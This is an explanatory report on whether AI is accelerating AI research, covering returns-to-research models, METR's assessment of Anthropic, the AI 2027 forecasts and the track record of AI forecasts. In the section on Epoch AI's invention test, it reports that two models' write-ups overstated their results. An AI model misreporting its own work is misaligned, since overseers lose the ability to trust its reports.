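Better training methods produce a more capable model from the same compute. If that model helps with research, it adds to the effort to find the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new gain takes more work than the last.

The balance depends on the returns to research, often written as r. This is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the research effort. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency requires four times as much work as the one before. The effort available has only doubled, so the next doubling takes twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling requires only 1.41 times as much work, so the next one takes about 0.71 times as long. Starting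 from a first doubling that takes a year, this gives:

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |

In the last column, the intervals never add up to more than 41 months, however many doublings follow, so some physical limit would have to break the pattern. Progress can still speed up greatly for a while when r is below one. If automation at first made research ten times faster, the doublings in the r = 0.5 column would take 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months. Efficiency would double four times in a year and a half, and the fifth doubling would take another 19 months.

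Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that both have tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. Other published estimates of algorithmic progress would give a different r. With the same growth in effort, r is about 0.8 if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and 2.1 if it grows tenfold.

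In practice AI does only part of the research, so the loop also depends on how much a better model adds to research effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, doubling efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. When r is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which means each point must add at least 15%.

As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Over about the same period, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, which is too low even with the fourfold figure, which is probably exaggerated. But 9% would be enough if r were 2.1. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on an uncertain estimate of past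 algorithmic progress, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising.

Fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop is strong enough to be self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which more productive researchers speed up progress without changing whether each improvement amplifies the next. The model also implies that companies sharing improvements could start a self-amplifying process together, even if none of them could do so alone.

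### Tasks and chips that hold research back

If AI speeds up only some of the work, the rest limits the overall gain:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research could go at most 5 times as fast.

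The same arithmetic can produce a short spurt of progress. Suppose training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part 100 times cheaper roughly halves the total cost, and further improvements to it save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

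Chips could be a tighter limit, because researchers need them to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments, rather than final training runs, took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. If they can choose better experiments or learn as much from small ones, the limit matters less. An attempt to measure how far labour can replace compute in AI research was inconclusive. A slower feedback loop could ease the shortage, since better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips.

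### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff examined Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29. According to extracts quoted by Mowshowitz, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency in pretraining and RL, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

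The 1.9-fold speed-up mentioned earlier is METR's comparison of Anthropic's AECI scores before and after October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 for its released models. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company had not released, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR thinks progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

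Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, as estimated, it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without using AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

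METR ruled out faster growth in training compute after seeing Anthropic's figures for each type of training. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so steady growth could not explain an acceleration. But ruling out compute as the cause doesn't establish that AI produced the gains.

The evidence for the link to AI comes partly from interviews and surveys. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and the company as a whole doesn't speed up as much as individuals do. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and that its fully autonomous contributions remain less important.

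METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. METR could publish its conclusions freely and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. Outsiders can compare the 1.9 estimate with public scores, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust.

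METR says it may have overstated the acceleration, because the AECI favours tasks that are easy to check or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could also have understated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen recently and AI is taking over more research tasks. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in this finding.

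### Faster coding and faster research

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and concise as the old.

Research output could grow much less than the amount of code. Suppose that output is proportional to the square root of the amount of coding and to the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, then multiplies output by about 2.8. Suppose instead that every experiment needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, and that researchers had spent half their time coding. Even if coding took no time, they could only double the number of experiments. They would need only twice as much code,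 so if they produced eight times as much, either much of it was wasted or the assumption of fixed proportions was wrong. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Controlled trials show smaller gains, though they used older AI tools. In early 2025, METR found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. In a later trial, METR estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. The true gain could be much larger, because some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI never entered the trial. By early 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

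Companies also publish measures of how much they use AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. It added that such adoption figures do not measure research progress on their own (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*).

Anthropic's measure is more relevant. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* cites the company's figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. If all tasks used to take equally long and those 26% now took no time at all, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a doubling in speed would therefore have to come from help with the other 74%, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data to near-complete automation by the end of 2027, but the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

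### Can AI invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of a harder part of AI research. Agents had to invent a training technique that matched the gains from one humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the human technique, and they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars.

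GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully match the human method. They had already been exposed to that method, so their scores provide little evidence about whether AI can invent such methods. One target is also too few to estimate how often AI would succeed at such work.

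*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar weakness in two case studies. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers and completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected the agents' results. Other evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

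These results are compatible with METR's. A researcher who supplies the ideas can work much faster with an agent that handles the engineering, even if the agent can't produce good ideas. But the limit described earlier still applies, because people have to do the remaining work.

### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario that dated the stages of this feedback loop. In the scenario, AI can do all of a leading company's coding by March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo's own median forecast at the time was 2028.

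The forecast behind the scenario began by extending METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would become a superhuman coder. The forecasters then gave each milestone a multiplier for the speed of algorithmic progress, such as 5 for a superhuman coder and 25 for a superhuman AI researcher. They estimated how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, and shortened that time using the multipliers. For example, four years of human work would take less than ten months at five times the speed.

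In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a detailed criticism, mainly of the first stage. One version of the forecast assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, even infinitely many doublings would take only 50 months in total. The formula therefore gives an early date almost regardless of how capable today's AI is, and the data could not show that the trend had this shape. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model.

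In December 2025 the project replaced it with a model closer to the feedback loop above. Its inputs include human and AI coding labour, compute for experiments and training, and research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The model combines these into research effort, applies diminishing returns and produces a range of dates for each milestone. Its date for full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's, mainly because the assumed AI speedup of research before then was smaller. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own estimates earlier by about a year and a half, partly because time horizons had been growing faster.

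Users of a model with many inputs have to guess many numbers. METR's *Notes* summarise a version that Kwa built with only eight parameters. In February 2026, this version predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

Early progress was slower than the scenario predicted. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75%. In early 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, though most of the events it described had happened on schedule.

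The prediction about research speed has done better. Mowshowitz considers METR's finding several months ahead of AI 2027, but the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, whereas METR's estimate of 1.9 also includes growing compute. If we assume for illustration that better methods normally account for half of all progress, METR's 80% share implies that AI has made Anthropic's algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast. The scenario's multiplier reaches 2 before January 2027 and 3 that month, so 2.4 in October 2026 is roughly on schedule. METR's range is wide enough that the true figure could be well behind the scenario or well ahead of it.

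The superhuman coder is forecast for March 2027. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, which is broader than coding. None met Epoch's standard for an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

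## How accurate have expert and crowd forecasts been?

Formulas and trend lines leave out much of what people in the field know, such as which methods look promising. Forecasters can use that knowledge by asking many people and combining their answers. The oldest detailed forecasts of this kind date from 2016, so there are now enough outcomes to check them against.

### Surveys, tournaments and the Brier score

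In a survey, researchers give a probability or a date for each event and usually gain nothing by being right. In a tournament, the organisers score everyone's answers to a fixed list of questions and reward the best. Platforms such as Metaculus keep a question open for months or years, let people revise their answers, and publish a combined forecast. In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%. Some tournaments recruit superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting on general subjects.

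Forecasts about AI can take years to score. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI. Only 69 of them had a clear answer by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023).

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't has squared errors of 0.04 and 0.09, for a Brier score of 0.065. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by saying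 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

### The 2016 milestones

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked when each of 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) checked which tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The table shows some of these tasks, with the date by which the researchers expected a 50% chance of success.

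| Task | 50% date | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new *Angry Birds* levels | 2019 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | No |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2024 | Yes |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | Yes |
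| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | No |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Levermore also answered no on the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games, despite DeepMind's Agent57 results, described earlier.

Levermore counted 10 of the 32 tasks as achieved by AI, and the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if every date had been 1.2 times as distant (0.25) or closer by the same factor (0.24). So the researchers' dates were not generally too late or too early, but they underestimated progress in text and code and overestimated it in games and robotics.

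A score of 0.21 is still not very impressive. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21, though nobody could have known in advance to choose 31%. Levermore's method also puts the researchers at a disadvantage, because it often rounds their probabilities down.

The worst errors were in mathematics, and they became clear only later. The researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a competition for university students, in about 2050. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in July 2025, and have since proved much harder theorems.

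### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues also asked about human-level AI, and repeated the question in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest of these surveys, which drew 2,778 responses. Some researchers estimated when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*.

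| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ by 69 years in the latest survey. Perhaps the researchers asked about occupations had just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and this made full automation seem harder.

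Forecasts also depend on the form of answer requested. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% gave answers that averaged 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the chance by fixed dates implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, so it depends partly on that choice.

The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is more informative because the wording stayed the same. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two. Opinion had hardly moved before then. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that put human-level AI at 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though that change could be chance. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 individual tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, so researchers evidently don't work out the date for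 human-level AI by adding up what they expect of particular tasks.

### MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad

In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's own group had released. Another was MMLU, the exam-style questions described earlier. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts for June 30, 2022 with the results:

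| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |

Both results were far into the tails of the forecasters' distributions. AI also did somewhat better than forecast at recognising actions in video, and somewhat worse at recognising images altered to fool it. Steinhardt had thought the MATH forecasts predicted too much progress, and he suspects that the typical machine-learning researcher would have made even worse forecasts.

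Luck greatly affected the size of the MATH error. Google's Minerva model set the 50.3% record, which was published on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have been too high instead of too low.

Forecasters did better the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Steinhardt's predictions and the Metaculus crowd's were both reasonable for June 2023. Hypermind's forecasters, however, again missed badly on MMLU.

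The largest comparison of experts and superforecasters began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. They argued with one another and could then revise their forecasts. Four of the questions about AI have resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

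| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question alone, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. A single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 30,000. But better language models improved all four results together, so the superforecasters' four misses amount to one large mistake about language models.

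Some forecasters also seem to have been unaware of recent results. In the first round of the tournament, around July 2022, their 95th percentile forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, though Minerva had just reached 50%. By June 2023, the best score was 69.6%.

Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the medians were not clearly more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend.

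### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Short-range forecasts have lately been better. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict the best scores of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results for 421 participants:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
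| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

These participants were unusual in that half of them expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy a year ahead doesn't show whose long-range views to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, short-range accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks.

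The participants' revenue forecasts were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error. Many of them assumed growth rates that at most tripled revenue, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only about $19 billion.

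The AI Futures Project and AI Digest can't fully score their new survey for 2026, described in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (AI Futures Project), until the year ends. Some other forecasts for 2026 already look too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 contest, recalls predicting in January that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by December, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. By November it was about 40 hours.

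In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to forecast the longest *80%* horizon by the end of 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. If β in METR's formula is 1, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 10 hours. If β is 0.6, it implies 4 hours. The median expert did not expect an 80% horizon of 8 hours until 2030.

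The panel's experts seem to expect faster progress in mathematics than the researchers surveyed earlier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (one of a few famous mathematical problems) by 2040. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind within 27 years, but their question was stricter because it required AI to work without further human input.

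### Which way do the errors run?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high. The main exception is SWE-bench Verified, where the AI Digest participants, Apollo Research and the AI 2027 scenario all predicted higher scores than models achieved.

Some forecasts of practical and economic effects have been too low and others too high. Revenue grew much faster than forecast, but the forecasters who underestimated it also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. AI 2027 overestimated how much AI would be speeding up AI research by the end of 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In 2016, researchers forecast too early a date for robots that fold laundry well, expecting them by 2022.

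One explanation is that a benchmark isolates the part of a job that a computer can practise and a program can mark. Robots also have to work reliably in ordinary homes, and public opinion depends on much besides what AI can do. This explanation is at best partial, because revenue doesn't fit it.

Famous misses make forecasters look more consistently wrong than they are. People still quote the 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad, but hardly anyone mentions the forecast that AI would master *Angry Birds* by 2019, which was too early. Quotations about Go are also selective, since some experts were nearly right. A fairer test scores every question on a list drawn up in advance, as Levermore did, and moving all the dates on that list earlier would have made the forecasts worse. The tournament's participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, since their median forecasts for carbon dioxide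 captured directly from the air in 2024 were at least 30 times too high.

### 2027 or 2050?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. The system must outperform that professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

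Someone whose forecasts matched the experts' median answers would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2057, after accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

Leaders of the top AI companies expect AGI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that some of them think it is one to four years away. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027.

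Different definitions account for part of this gap. A system could match Nobel winners in most fields years before it could outperform top professionals in every occupation, because the second date depends on the hardest occupation. The panel's date also includes the time it takes most panellists to agree. The 69-year difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations shows how much wording alone can change a forecast.

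People disagree even when they use the same definition. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* spells out Anthropic's prediction in more detail and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Staff at AI companies may know about unreleased models, but they also have reasons to believe in their employer's plans, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each affects their forecasts.

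It is hard to tell whether outside opinion is catching up. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a date of 2060 for advanced AI and experts gave 2046. The dates from the 2026 survey are 13 years earlier for superforecasters and four years later for experts, but the two surveys defined the milestone differently. The institute's panel provides a cleaner comparison, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals' ratings changed by less than a point.

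### AI models as forecasters

AI models can make forecasts too, and they are improving. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models had better Brier scores than the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own results, found that AI forecasters performed close to the site's combined human forecast but still behind its professionals.

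*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, on scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 correctly chose which of four approaches would lead to an advance 79% of the time, but when asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

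All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months. Human forecasts of benchmark progress have tended to be too late as well, but the models' error is partly a result of the test's design. Every advance with a date to predict had already happened by March 2026, so a model could guess many years too late but at most a couple of years too early.
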